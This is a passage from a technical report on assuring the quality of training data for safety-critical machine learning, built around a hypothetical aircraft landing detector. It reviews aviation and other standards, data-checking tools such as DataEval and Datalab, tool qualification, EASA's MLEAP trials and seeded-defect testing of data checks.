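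They also tested the unchanged networks 34 months later, with a newer phone and a person whose recordings they had not used for training. In 95% of 299 training runs, precision was at least 0.39 on the 42 locations still accessible, or 16.5 times what guessing would achieve. That is impressive for a magnetic signal barely stronger than the sensor noise, but a landing detector with that precision would be dangerous. The phone, the person and the date all changed, so the result doesn't show how much each affected precision.

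Comparing inputs can't reveal every important difference. The same low airspeed, for instance, may need different labels on the two aircraft, a problem DataEval calls concept drift. To detect concept drift, the team needs labelled landings by the unmanned aircraft, which it could collect in shadow mode.

### Merging and reuse

Another team's landings can fill gaps in a data set, but the two teams may define the same label differently. Suppose the other team starts the label Landing when all the wheels carry weight, while the detector's team starts it at first contact. Each set is correct under its own definition, but training on both gives the network contradictory labels for the time between those two moments. If the videos still exist, someone can relabel one set. Otherwise, the detector's team should leave out the samples from that interval and verify touchdown detection on landings labelled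 under its own definition.

Even a second visit to the same site can require this kind of work. When Platte and colleagues returned to the mine, the markers that defined the locations were gone. They reconstructed the positions from plans and landmarks, which made some boundaries uncertain. They also had to correct the direction labels for five markers because they had walked that part in the opposite direction.

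Comparing the labels of items that appear in several sources can reveal conflicting definitions. In *Scoring, Not Learning*, 5.7% of the test images were in groups of identical or nearly identical photographs with more than one product name. A merged set also needs a new search for leakage, because one source's training data may contain another's verification data.

Sensor settings need the same attention, since a different filter or sampling rate can let a model recognise which data set an example came from and use that as a shortcut. Licences may also conflict, for example if one prohibits commercial use and another prevents the team from giving copies to an independent assessor.

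After an extension or a move to a new use, some of the earlier evidence remains valid:

| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Add 40 landings with the same aircraft and sensors | Format checks and label audits of the old landings | Check the new landings, then repeat the coverage counts and the searches for duplicates and contradictory pairs |
| Merge another team's landings | The same | All of the above, plus a comparison of definitions, units and sensor settings, and a table of source against label |
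| Fit a different altimeter to the unmanned aircraft | Labels taken from video | Comparison with the target, searches for contradictory pairs, and the fault cases |
| Use the data for a heavier aircraft | Labels and format checks | Data requirements, coverage of the new ODD, and all comparisons with the aircraft in use |

Checks on individual samples usually remain valid when a data set is extended, but checks on pairs, counts or distributions do not. The network must also be tested again whenever it is retrained or used unchanged with a new sensor or aircraft. If the team moves old verification landings into the training data, it must find new ones to verify the next version.

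## What standards ask for and what present toolsets provide

Area D7 on Banks and Ashmore's list requires training data to conform to standards. In DO-178C, these are mainly rules that a project writes for itself before work begins, such as how to phrase a requirement. The landing team needs similar rules, for example that every height is in feet and that Landing begins when any wheel first touches the ground. A reviewer can easily check a data set against these rules. Published standards are harder to check against because they seldom set numerical thresholds for a data set to meet, and several are still drafts.

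| Document | Field | Does it bind? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept papers | Aviation | No, they are guidance | Issue 02 dates from 2024, Issue 03 is a proposal |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Not yet | Proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Only where a regulator accepts it | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Only by contract | Published in December 2024 |
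| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Medical devices | No, it is guidance | Still a draft in April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Any | Only by contract | Main parts published in 2024 and 2025 |
| Article 10 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI | Yes, once it applies | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Aviation

EASA uses the term learning assurance for the planned work that gives confidence in the data, the training and the resulting model. It publishes its guidance as concept papers. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA opened for ten weeks of comments in June 2026, adds systems with more autonomy and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

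In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the controls that regulators should look for. These cover how developers collect, select and label data, and whether the data is representative and of good quality. The paper suggests asking applicants how they protected their data sets and whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. These questions are sensible, but the paper doesn't define what a sufficient answer is, so the landing team could answer them all honestly with only four landings on wet gravel in its data.

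EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications responding to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 10. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal.

EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering organisation, are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983 for aircraft and air-traffic systems that contain machine learning. The work has taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a target of June 2026 and lists about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, gives 31 December 2026 for the main document and June 2027 for a companion report on use cases.

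The standard's first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to Level C of the aviation scale. Level C is for failures with major effects, Level B for hazardous ones and Level A for catastrophic ones. The landing detector is the right kind of model, but its level may still exclude it. The team must first carry out a hazard assessment, and a false "Landed" that could destroy the aircraft would probably put the detector at Level A or B, where the standard does not apply. The team might lower the level by redesigning the aircraft so that the detector alone cannot cause the accident, for example by blocking the brakes and the power cut until an independent conventional sensor also indicates a landing.

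The first issue also excludes information security, so it will be of little help against deliberate corruption of data. EUROCAE plans a separate report on security.

According to Cappi and colleagues, the draft has developers describe the operating conditions as parameters that people can understand, then attach data quality requirements to each. For example, a requirement on image brightness might specify a range of values and a distribution over that range, which could differ between airports. Cappi and colleagues worked with requirements for source suitability, completeness, representativeness and accuracy. The draft also distinguishes several kinds of unusual data, such as outliers and edge cases, and calls for a criterion for when the team has considered enough of them. These demands are closer to being checkable than EASA's questions, but developers still have to choose and justify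 the limits.

### Road vehicles, medical devices and data quality in general

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for road vehicles that use AI. It gives a data set a life cycle much like that of a component. Developers analyse how faults in the data could contribute to harm, write safety requirements for the data set, then design, collect, verify and maintain it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* builds its framework on these guidelines. A PAS (publicly available specification) is provisional, and ISO must review it within three years, so the status of ISO/PAS 8800 may change by the end of 2027.

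Makers of medical devices manage risk under ISO 14971, which regulators widely recognise. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), the draft of ISO/TS 24971-2, explains how to apply that standard to devices with machine learning, without changing its requirements. The draft covers data management, unwanted bias and information security, and an annex gives examples of hazards. Voting on it ended in November 2025, but a Slovenian edition dated April 2026, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), is still a draft.

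It recommends that manufacturers set acceptance criteria at the start of the project, before they have a model to judge. This would also help the landing team, because a team that has already calculated its pair coverage as 96.2% will be tempted to set the minimum at 95%.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in any field. Part 2 defines characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, balance, relevance and representativeness, and ways to measure them. These characteristics overlap heavily with the four properties that Ashmore and colleagues proposed. Other parts cover how to manage and govern data quality. An organisation can claim conformity with the management requirements in Part 3, but the series cannot set limits for a particular hazard, because an error rate that is harmless in film recommendations could be fatal in an aircraft.

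Because so many standards documents overlap, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have written a guide to them, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024). It describes how published and planned standards relate to one another and to regulations, but imposes no requirements of its own.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also manage the data's collection, origin and labelling, state their assumptions, assess whether they have enough suitable data, and identify gaps. They must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, a requirement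 EASA quotes in slides on its own proposal.

Standard Intelligence's *Data governance*, a compliance guide, calls these requirements among the most prescriptive in the Act. It summarises them as relevance, representativeness, freedom from errors and completeness, but omits the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". Under these qualifiers, thirty wrong labels among 100,000 would not automatically break the law, but the provider would need to show that it had made a serious effort to find them.

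The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 10 will affect the landing detector only indirectly. The Act mostly leaves civil aircraft to aviation law, but under Article 108 the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account in new aviation rules. EASA's proposal is part of that process. If the aircraft is purely military, neither the Act nor EASA's rules apply, and the team would have to satisfy a military regulator.

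### The Data Safety Guidance

The Safety-Critical Systems Club released version 4.0 of its guidance on data in February 2026. SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), the first of three volumes, contains 50 objectives. Anyone who claims conformity must provide evidence for 47 of them. An organisation may depart from the other three if it documents and approves the reasons. The guidance is voluntary, and other standards normally take precedence where they conflict with it.

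The objectives follow six principles. The first five are the principles of Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, from which Banks and Ashmore also started, applied to data. The fourth, for example, now concerns hazards that arise from how a system uses its data. SCSC illustrates it with a ship's chart display, on which small features can disappear in a wide view even though the chart is correct. Similarly, the landing detector could receive correct heights that its computer then stores in steps of 2 feet, hiding the last moments before a gentle touchdown. The new sixth principle is to maintain the other five through every change and reuse. The landing team would therefore have to review its evidence if it moved the detector to a heavier aircraft.

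The guidance also lists 24 properties of data whose loss may create a hazard. Several correspond to the nine areas. For example, format and accuracy correspond to D4, completeness to D3, and verifiability to D9. Others have similar names but different meanings. Traceability here means linking data back to their source, not to requirements as in D1. Consistency means a common view of the world, such as shared units, so a dataset could be consistent in this sense and still contain the contradictory landings that D6 addresses.

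The 24 properties do not include balance or freedom from bias, although the foreword mentions bias as a training data problem. The list probably omits them because it has to cover all safety-related data, such as railway signal layouts and nautical charts. A misplaced rock makes a chart faulty, but a set of landings can be biased even when every sample is correct. SCSC calls the list non-exhaustive and discusses machine learning in the second volume. A team that uses the list for training data should add balance and representativeness.

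One of the newer properties, which SCSC calls "Goldilocks", requires the right amount of data, neither too much nor too little. The first of two cases behind it shows how too much data can defeat a check. A failed transceiver filled a data bus, a shared communication line, with random noise. The receivers had error-detecting codes, but their designers had planned for occasional errors. Several apparently valid messages got through every second, and the resulting behaviour could have killed someone. If a check accepts one random message in 65,536 and 200,000 arrive every second, it accepts about three of them.

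In the second case, a team studying possible failures had not considered what would happen if a system kept rejecting bad data for a long time. The landing team could make the same mistake. Code that marks impossible heights as missing works well for a single faulty reading, but the altimeter may give impossible heights for the whole approach.

The guidance is stricter about tools than the other documents described here. Teams must justify the tools they use to analyse data, and must use trusted tools to produce verification evidence. SCSC says these should be appropriately qualified and justified. The tools must also suit the data safety assurance level, which grades how rigorously a team must demonstrate the data's properties.

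### DataEval

DataEval is probably the broadest open-source package for checking training data. The US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the work. DataEval (2026), the documentation of version 1.1.0, describes it as software for developing and analysing computer vision data sets. The package has five main modules:

| Module | What it offers | Possible use |
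|---|---|---|
| Core | Separate calculations on arrays of numbers | Estimate the lowest achievable error from nearest neighbours |
| Quality | Searches for duplicates and outliers | Find repeated images |
| Bias | Measures of balance and diversity | Find a recording site that predicts the label |
| Shift | Tests for changed distributions | Compare data from service with training data |
| Performance | Forecasts of how accuracy grows with more data | Decide whether to collect more |

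The core functions accept arrays of numbers. Some of the other modules also accept whole data sets in a format called MAITE, short for Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering. For image classification, each sample consists of an image, a label and metadata. For object detection, the label gives a class, a box and a score for every object. The metadata only has to contain an identifier, so a correctly formatted data set can still lack everything the bias module needs, such as the weather or the recording site.

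The results are tables. In an example from DataEval, a search of a public image collection returns three pairs of near duplicates, with each image's position and the method that found it. The developers recommend keeping only one image from each group before training. The table doesn't show whether the data set is acceptable. An engineer who wants to use the search as a test has to add an acceptance criterion, such as that no group may include images from both the training and verification data.

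DataEval's documentation for test engineers matches functions to their tasks. For example, an engineer can check whether test data resemble real operation by using the measures of completeness, coverage, balance and diversity. The documentation states that the package does not address robustness to attacks or natural disturbances, though its clustering function can help find edge cases.

The landing team could use only part of this. It could put the four readings from each moment into an array and estimate how much the classes overlap. But DataEval's image hashes and brightness measures would be useless, and its format for whole data sets requires height, width and colour channels. The team would also have to track which readings come from the same landing.

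DataEval's developers claim that it identifies data problems "before they become model failures". Several of its methods are well established, but nobody appears to have published a trial measuring how many problems the package finds and misses.

### Datalab, RADISH and Fraunhofer's notebooks

Datalab, from the company Cleanlab, works on more kinds of data. It uses a trained model's class probabilities, internal features, or both, rather than the images or text themselves, so it can check any data for which the user has such a model. Snorrason and colleagues, who developed it, say the same code works for images, text, tables and audio. It looks for wrong labels, outliers, near duplicates, ambiguous samples and signs that the samples are not independent. For each problem, it scores every sample and the data set as a whole.

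Datalab looks for common faults without users having to specify what form they take, whereas ordinary data validation relies on users to define each check from their own knowledge. A safety argument also needs the checks that only an expert would think of, such as whether the airspeed rises after touchdown. Users can add these to Datalab themselves.

Snorrason and colleagues also recommend repeating the process. A better model finds more faults, and the corrected data then train a still better model. This should work for scattered mistakes, but if the model has learned a systematic labelling error, each round may change more of the correct labels to match that error.

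SCSC describes RADISH, by contrast, as a prototype, developed with the company Mission Critical Applications, that helps automate the processes in the *Data Safety Guidance*. These include listing the data a system uses, linking risks to that data and tracing requirements between levels of design. RADISH could help the landing team organise its evidence, but SCSC does not mention it inspecting training samples.

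Germany's Fraunhofer institute for software engineering and partners including the University of York developed the pyAC framework to connect such inspections to an assurance case. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) explain in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* that data scientists seldom know the tools safety engineers use to write assurance cases. pyAC lets them work instead in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, code and results in one document.

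In pyAC, a claim is a statement that needs support, a measure is a way to support it, and a blueprint gives step-by-step instructions for carrying out the measure. Suppose the landing team claims that its verification labels are correct enough. The measure is to find and correct wrong labels, and the blueprint uses confident learning to flag labels that may be wrong, which people then check against the video. When the team runs the notebook, pyAC records the data and model versions used. The team then writes a conclusion about how far the result supports the claim.

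An outside assessor can also rerun the code in the notebooks instead of relying on a copied figure. However, a person writes the conclusion, and pyAC stores it whether it is weak or strong. Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate the framework on labels for traffic signs, but do not measure how many errors it finds or whether it saves time. They leave its integration with other assurance-case tools, including one for AMLAS, to future work.

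### The tools against the nine areas

In the table below, "covered" means that a tool has ready-made checks for the main parts of an area, for the kinds of data it accepts. "Documentation" means that the entry is based on the developers' description, and "trial" means that a published study has tested the method. The Datalab column is based on the list of checks Datalab had at its launch in 2023.

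| Area | DataEval | Datalab | pyAC | RADISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, intent of requirements | Absent | Absent | Partly (documentation) | Partly (documentation) |
| D2, no bias | Partly (documentation) | Partly (documentation) | Absent | Absent |
| D3, enough data | Covered (documentation) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| D4, correct form and meaning | Partly (documentation) | Partly (trial) | Partly (trial) | Absent |
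| D5, abnormal conditions | Partly (documentation) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| D6, no contradictions | Partly (documentation) | Partly (documentation) | Absent | Absent |
| D7, standards | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly (documentation) |
| D8, target computer | Partly (documentation) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| D9, verifiable | Partly (documentation) | Partly (documentation) | Partly (documentation) | Absent |

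Only one of the 36 cells is rated "covered", and even that rating is generous. DataEval can measure coverage, balance and the effect of more data, but it cannot determine how many landings in fog are enough. For D5, it can count landings with a failed altimeter if the metadata record the failure, but it does not identify which failures the data should contain. For D8, its tests for changed distributions could detect that the recorder and the aircraft's computer produce different numbers.

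Both trial entries refer to the audit of public data sets by Northcutt and colleagues. The audit is evidence for confident learning, the method that Datalab and pyAC's example use, but not for either product as a whole.

Using all four tools together would not cover the whole list, although every area has full or partial coverage from at least one of them. For D1, for instance, pyAC links claims to evidence and RADISH handles requirements, but neither links individual landings to requirements. DataTrace does this for runway signs. A team using all four would also have to convert its data for each tool and combine the results by hand.

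### What a general toolset needs

More checks alone would not solve this problem. The checks first need shared information about each sample. A common metadata format for the landing data might contain:

| Field | Example | Check that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Landing number | 31 | Separation of training and verification data |
| Strip, aircraft and date | Strip 4, aircraft 2, 9 May | Choice of landings to hold out |
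| Operating conditions | Dry gravel, 12-knot crosswind | Coverage and bias |
| Sensor and software versions | Altimeter 0172, version 3.1 | Search for shortcuts |
| Source | Recorded, or the generative tool's version | Comparison of synthetic with recorded data |
| Labeller and label definition | Labeller B, definition 2 | Tracing of systematic label errors |
| Data requirements | Requirement 7 | Traceability |

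MAITE requires only the identifier, and Croissant mainly describes the data set as a whole. Either could include more fields, but tools can use those fields only if everyone gives them the same names and meanings.

The toolset then needs adapters that convert each kind of data into a form its checks can use. An image adapter might supply features from a network, while a text adapter might split documents into passages. An adapter for time series, such as recorded landings, has to preserve the order of the readings and the landing each one belongs to. For tests that assume independent samples, it should also be able to reduce a landing to one row of values, such as the peak jolt and the rate of descent. Every adapter has to specify what counts as one independent case, such as a landing, a patient or a drive.

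Thresholds should come from the hazard analysis rather than the package's defaults. The landing data needs separate limits for different labelling errors. If a labeller marks a flying aircraft as Landed, the network may learn to cut the power in the air, whereas marking a stopped aircraft as Landing might only delay the brakes. The team could allow the first error in one label in 10,000 and the second in one in 100. To support these limits with 95% confidence, it would need to find no such errors in 29,956 and 299 independent labels respectively. A toolset should store each limit with the hazard it addresses and the reason for the number, so that a reviewer can challenge it.

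Each result should also include the data's hash and the tool's version, settings and random seed. The toolset can then mark a result as out of date when any of these changes, and rerun only what is necessary. For example, if the team adds 40 landings to an existing 200, a search for contradictory pairs has to compare only the 8,780 new pairs out of 28,680, provided the scaling and limits stay the same.

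Finally, each result should link to the claim it supports in the assurance case. If data from new landings raises the label error rate above its limit, the toolset should mark the claim as unsupported until someone resolves it. pyAC has the basic structure for this, but the person who updates the notebook still has to judge what the new result means for the claim.

### Tool qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a tool can be trusted for the evidence it is used to produce. Under DO-178C, a tool needs it when a team uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process and does not verify its output. A companion standard, DO-330, has five levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. DO-178C was not written for training data, but the team could apply its criteria by analogy:

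| Use of the tool | What could go wrong | Comparable level |
|---|---|---|
| A script deletes outliers, or a generative tool makes training samples | The tool puts a fault into the data | TQL-1 to TQL-4, depending on the software level |
| A label checker finds little, so the team skips the random audit | The tool misses a fault, and so does everyone else | TQL-4 at Levels A and B, otherwise TQL-5 |
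| A script counts the landings in each condition | The tool misses a gap | TQL-5 |

ISO 26262 takes a similar approach for cars, based on whether a fault in the tool could affect safety and how likely other steps are to catch it.

EASA proposes the same principle for AI-based tools in approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, EASA wants qualification that matches the risk. Both cases could apply to confident learning. People check every label it flags, so a false alarm only wastes time. But if the team treats the unflagged labels as correct, it relies on the tool without verification, and that use needs qualification. The team can reduce this reliance by auditing a random sample of the unflagged labels.

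To qualify a tool, the team has to specify what the tool must do and then test whether it does. "Finds label errors" is too vague to test, so the requirement should be more like "flags at least 90% of touchdown labels that are more than half a second late". The team also has to check that the program calculates its formula correctly, but a program that does so may still miss the late labels.

The results also apply only to the configuration the team tested. DataEval runs on five versions of Python and on different versions of PyTorch, the machine-learning library it uses, with or without a graphics processor. Different configurations can produce slightly different features for the same image, so a pair of images near the limit may count as duplicates on one computer but not on another. The team should keep all software versions fixed and repeat the qualification tests after an update. None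 of the four tools appears to come with published qualification evidence, so a team that wants to meet SCSC's demand for trusted tools will have to produce its own.

### The case for domain-specific tools

One objection to a general toolset is that the most valuable checks depend on knowledge of the domain. Much of the evidence supports this. Justo Miro and colleagues found errors in vehicle positions by using the physics of lidar and moving cars. Cappi and colleagues needed the geometry of a camera to convert a distance to the runway into a size in pixels. A general tool lacks such knowledge, including the fact that a laser altimeter may give false readings over wet ground.

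Many data assurance tasks are the same in every field, such as hashing files, counting combinations of conditions, calculating sample sizes, keeping related samples together, and recording which version of a tool produced a result. They are easy to get wrong, as the leakage in studies of brain scans and seizures shows. If every team writes its own code for them, each can repeat the same mistakes and must qualify its own version. With a shared tool, many users can find and report the same fault, though a fault that nobody notices will affect them all.

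The objection is therefore strongest for the meaning of the data in D4, the fault cases in D5 and the target computer in D8. It is much weaker for traceability, coverage counts and the separation of verification data. A sensible design is a general core to which teams can add domain checks. Datalab and pyAC already allow such additions to a limited extent. For the landing detector, the core would manage the records, counts, splits and results. The team would write the checks for impossible descents, touchdown timing and altimeter faults, and an expert on the aircraft would have to review them.

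## How the checks can themselves be tested

To qualify a data check, a team has to show that it finds most of the defects it is designed to find and raises few false alarms, using data that nobody used to tune it. The team also has to show that the check finds the defects that matter to safety. Recall is the share of real defects that the check flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real defects.

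Tuning can distort both measures. If a developer adjusts a label checker's threshold until it catches every known error in one set of landings, its recall on those landings is 100% by design. To measure how well the checker works elsewhere, the developer must test it on landings they have never seen.

Overall recall can also hide the result that matters most. Suppose a set of landings contains 270 mild labelling errors, in which a stopped aircraft has the label Landing, and 30 dangerous ones, in which a flying aircraft has the label Landed:

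| | Mild errors found | Dangerous errors found | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 237 of 270 | 3 of 30 | 80% |
| Checker B | 150 of 270 | 30 of 30 | 60% |

The landing team should choose B. If the 30 dangerous errors are independent and typical, finding all of them also supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that B finds at least 90% of such errors. That claim requires at least 29 errors with no misses.

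The recall a check needs depends on its purpose. Jöckel and colleagues distinguish data analysis, which looks for weak points to fix them, from data testing, which estimates how many remain. A checker that finds half the wrong labels is useful for analysis, but it is useful for testing only if the team knows its recall.

Sahu and Carlan wrote in 2024 that there was still no indication of how measures of data quality help to detect or reduce defects in machine-learning components. In their two case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks, models scored lower on enlarged test sets, but either harder samples or wrong labels could explain the lower scores.

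### The MLEAP trials

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the two-year MLEAP project, probably contains the most extensive trial of data checks for aviation. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work for EASA, and the opinions in the report are theirs. One of the project's three tasks was to find out how engineers can assess whether data are complete and representative.

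The team reviewed more than 80 references and sorted them by more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties, such as model size, label quality and the age of the data. It then tried the methods that looked applicable, first on small public data sets, then on larger ones it knew well, and finally on three aviation uses. These were transcribing air-traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions.

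| Method | What it does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Projects samples onto a few axes so that people can look for gaps | Unexplained gaps in the collision data; few, scattered samples of lightning damage |
| Search for uncovered patterns | Lists combinations of recorded conditions with too few samples | Few recordings of women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents |
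| Entropy | Measures the variety of brightness levels or labels | A coarse check of images |
| Similarity of speech embeddings | Compares the numbers that a network computes from recordings | Unstable scores; the team dropped it |
| Cleanlab | Flags likely wrong labels, outliers and duplicates | Plausible flags on handwritten digits; three false alarms on aircraft |
| Neuron coverage | Counts the network units that each sample activates | On digits, wrong answers activated more units than right ones |
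| Feature-space measures | Examine how a network separates the classes | Informative on digits, inconclusive on aircraft damage |
| Completeness ratios | Count missing values | In a list of *Titanic* passengers, 8% of values were missing, but 79% of passengers lacked at least one |
| Risk-based checklist | Compares the data with the population in use | Exposed missing groups, but needed outside statistics and experts |

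The search for uncovered patterns is the easiest to apply to the landing data. It starts with general patterns, such as "gravel", and adds conditions one at a time. If the minimum is 30 landings and only four took place on wet gravel, it reports "wet gravel" but not the narrower patterns within it, such as wet gravel in fog, which keeps the list of gaps short. The method works only on recorded conditions, so the team couldn't use it on the aircraft photographs, which had too little metadata.

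EASA's *MLEAP* reports that no method isolated even a subset of the factors and that all the methods needed expert interpretation. Its executive summary nevertheless calls the results encouraging, partly because the team dismissed few methods. That is a weak reason, because in most of the trials nobody knew which defects the data contained, so the team could seldom have noticed when a method missed one.

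For example, the team believed that the collision data were complete and expected principal component analysis to show an even cloud of points. Instead, the points fell in separate vertical lines. The team later noticed that most variables took only a few distinct values, which probably explains the lines, but it called the result inconclusive. The first axis also accounted for all the variation. This could be an artefact of units, because distances in feet are much larger numbers than angles in radians and will dominate the analysis without rescaling. The team listed the scaling among the things it still had to check.

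### When the right answer was known

The trial of speech embeddings was more conclusive because the team compared a data set with an exact copy, which should score 1. Three attempts with the first network scored 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66. The team found that this network produced different output each time it processed the same recording.

Three other networks then compared two sets of three spoken commands with the same meanings but different words, such as "Increase the sound" and "Volume up". The average scores over ten runs were 0.86, 0.66 and 0.52, and the best network's scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. Someone who didn't already know how similar the two sets were could have learned almost nothing from these scores. Each comparison took about ten minutes.

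Every comparison tool should report no difference when it compares a data set with itself, and this test takes little effort. The landing team could also compare one random half of its landings with the other half. The tool should then report no more difference than chance would produce.

The Cleanlab trials had no such reference. The package, which includes Datalab, reported 3,445 problems among 60,000 handwritten digits, including 2,602 outliers and 120 wrong labels. The team looked at examples and found a mixture of real errors, ambiguous digits and false alarms, but did not count them. It then replaced the check's classifier, which was 97% accurate, with one that was 75% accurate. Most of the flagged digits it inspected were now clear to a person. Any measurement of such a tool's recall therefore applies only to the model used in the test.

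Cleanlab found no label problems in the aircraft photographs used as test data. When the team ran it on the images used to develop the model, it flagged three labels, all of them correct. Neither result shows how well Cleanlab finds wrong labels, because nobody knew how many of the test labels were wrong, and the model had already learned the labels of its training images.

### Readings that a known answer would have corrected

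Several of the team's more positive interpretations are doubtful. The data included only 37 photographs of lightning damage, and altered copies of these add no new lightning strikes. Yet when the team added 20 altered copies of each example of damage and the plot filled up, they took this as a sign that the data had become more complete. They could have tested for this weakness by removing one kind of damage, adding copies of the rest, and checking whether the plot still showed a gap.

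The team also concluded from neuron coverage that the lightning data were fairly representative, at least between the training and test sets, although the test set contained only three photographs, according to the report.

The entropy results may even support the opposite conclusion. The entropy of an image is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is usually the share of pixels with brightness level $i$. The team calculated the maximum possible entropy from the number of pixels, as 19.6 bits for the photographs of dents and 23.9 bits for those of lightning damage. The measured values averaged about 7, so the team judged the photographs to be simple. But with the usual 256 brightness levels, the maximum is $\log_2 256$, or 8 bits, for an image of any size. The highest measured values were close to 8 in both sets, although the lightning photographs had 20 times as many pixels, which suggests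 that 8 was the real limit. In that case the photographs had nearly as much variety as this measure allows.

Entropy calculated this way also does not depend on what a picture shows, because shuffling all the pixels leaves it unchanged. The team found similar entropies in two sets of plant photographs from different kinds of camera and suggested that one set could represent the other, but photographs of an unrelated subject, such as gravel, might also have had similar entropies.

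The checklist trials had a similar weakness. The team applied a checklist from the software-industry group BSA to recordings of 400 French speakers, as if they were training data for a system that identifies criminals by voice. It correctly found that all the speakers came from one occupational group. For age, it divided the range in the data by the range in the population:

$$\frac{83-25}{118-13}\approx 0.55$$

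Adding one 13-year-old and one 118-year-old would raise this score to 1, even if everyone else were 50. Testing the formula on a deliberately unbalanced set would quickly reveal the fault.

MLEAP is still a valuable record of engineers trying to use these methods. It shows which methods run on which kinds of data and how much preparation they need, and it describes in detail where they fail. But the landing team can't learn from it what share of its defects any of the methods would find.

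### Seeded defects

In a seeded-defect trial, engineers put known faults into data and count how many a check finds. Suppose the landing team changes 300 labels in a copy of 10,000 samples and keeps a secret list of the changes. A label checker flags 400 samples, and 240 of them are on the list. People compare the other 160 with the video and find 60 original errors and 100 correct labels.

The checker finds 240 of the 300 seeded errors, so its recall on them is 80%. Of the 400 items it flags, 240 are seeded errors and 60 are original errors, so its precision is 75%. If it also finds 80% of the original errors, there were 60/0.8 = 75 of them, and 15 remain. Even if that assumption holds, chance alone makes anything from about 6 to 25 remaining errors plausible.

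The trial's precision is misleading because most of the errors were seeded. On the original data, the same checker would probably flag the 60 original errors and the 100 correct labels, for a precision of 60/160, or about 38%. A team that expected a quarter of the flagged labels to be false alarms would find that more than half were.

The estimate of 15 remaining errors depends on original errors being as easy to find as seeded ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. If the team has already cleaned its data, the easy errors are gone. People also make mistakes mainly near touchdown, whereas a script that changes random labels will put most of its errors in the long stretches of steady flight, where the correct label is obvious.

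The consequences are large:

| Share of original errors the checker finds | Original errors in total | Errors that remain | Expected in a random audit of 500 unflagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 150 | 90 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 300 | 240 | 12.6 |

The team can test the assumption by auditing 500 unflagged labels and comparing the result with the last column, which leaves out the 60 seeded errors that the checker missed. If the audit finds a dozen errors, the original errors were much harder to find than the seeded ones. If it finds none, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 57 remain, which is consistent with the estimate of 15 but doesn't establish it.

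The team can make the assumption more plausible by seeding realistic errors and reporting the recall for each kind. Suppose half of the 300 seeded errors were random changes and the other half came from marking touchdown half a second late:

| Seeded error | Seeded | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong label | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Late touchdown | 150 | 93 | 62% |

If all 60 original errors that the checker found were late touchdowns, the better estimate is about 97 errors in total (60/0.62), with 37 remaining. The 62% is also less certain than a sample of 150 labels would suggest, because each late touchdown produces five wrong labels, so the 150 labels represent only 30 separate mistakes.

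This design can't test whether the checker detects an error that affects every landing. To test that, the team would have to delay the touchdown labels throughout the copy. A checker that relies on a model trained on the same labels would probably miss the delay.

Seeding also raises the error rate, which can affect the trial. Adding 300 errors to the 75 original ones raises the rate from 0.75% to 3.75%, and a checker that trains a model on these labels may perform worse. Several rounds with 30 seeded errors each would disturb the data less. The team should also store the seeded copies apart from the real data and check the training files against their signed hashes afterwards, so that no seeded error ends up in the detector's training data.

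The same technique can test human reviewers. A supervisor seeds errors into the samples they check, and the share they catch shows how effective the review is. The reviewers may know that errors are seeded, but not which samples are seeded.

Deliberately introducing faults into the data can also test most other checks. An engineer can delete every landing in rain at night and see whether a coverage tool reports the gap, or copy ten verification landings into the training data and see whether a duplicate search finds them. Existing software can help. Jöckel and colleagues cite Badgers, a Python package that generates data-quality deficits. Someone would still have to write the domain-specific faults for the landing detector, such as an altimeter that reads too high over wet ground.

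### Benchmarks and changing rankings

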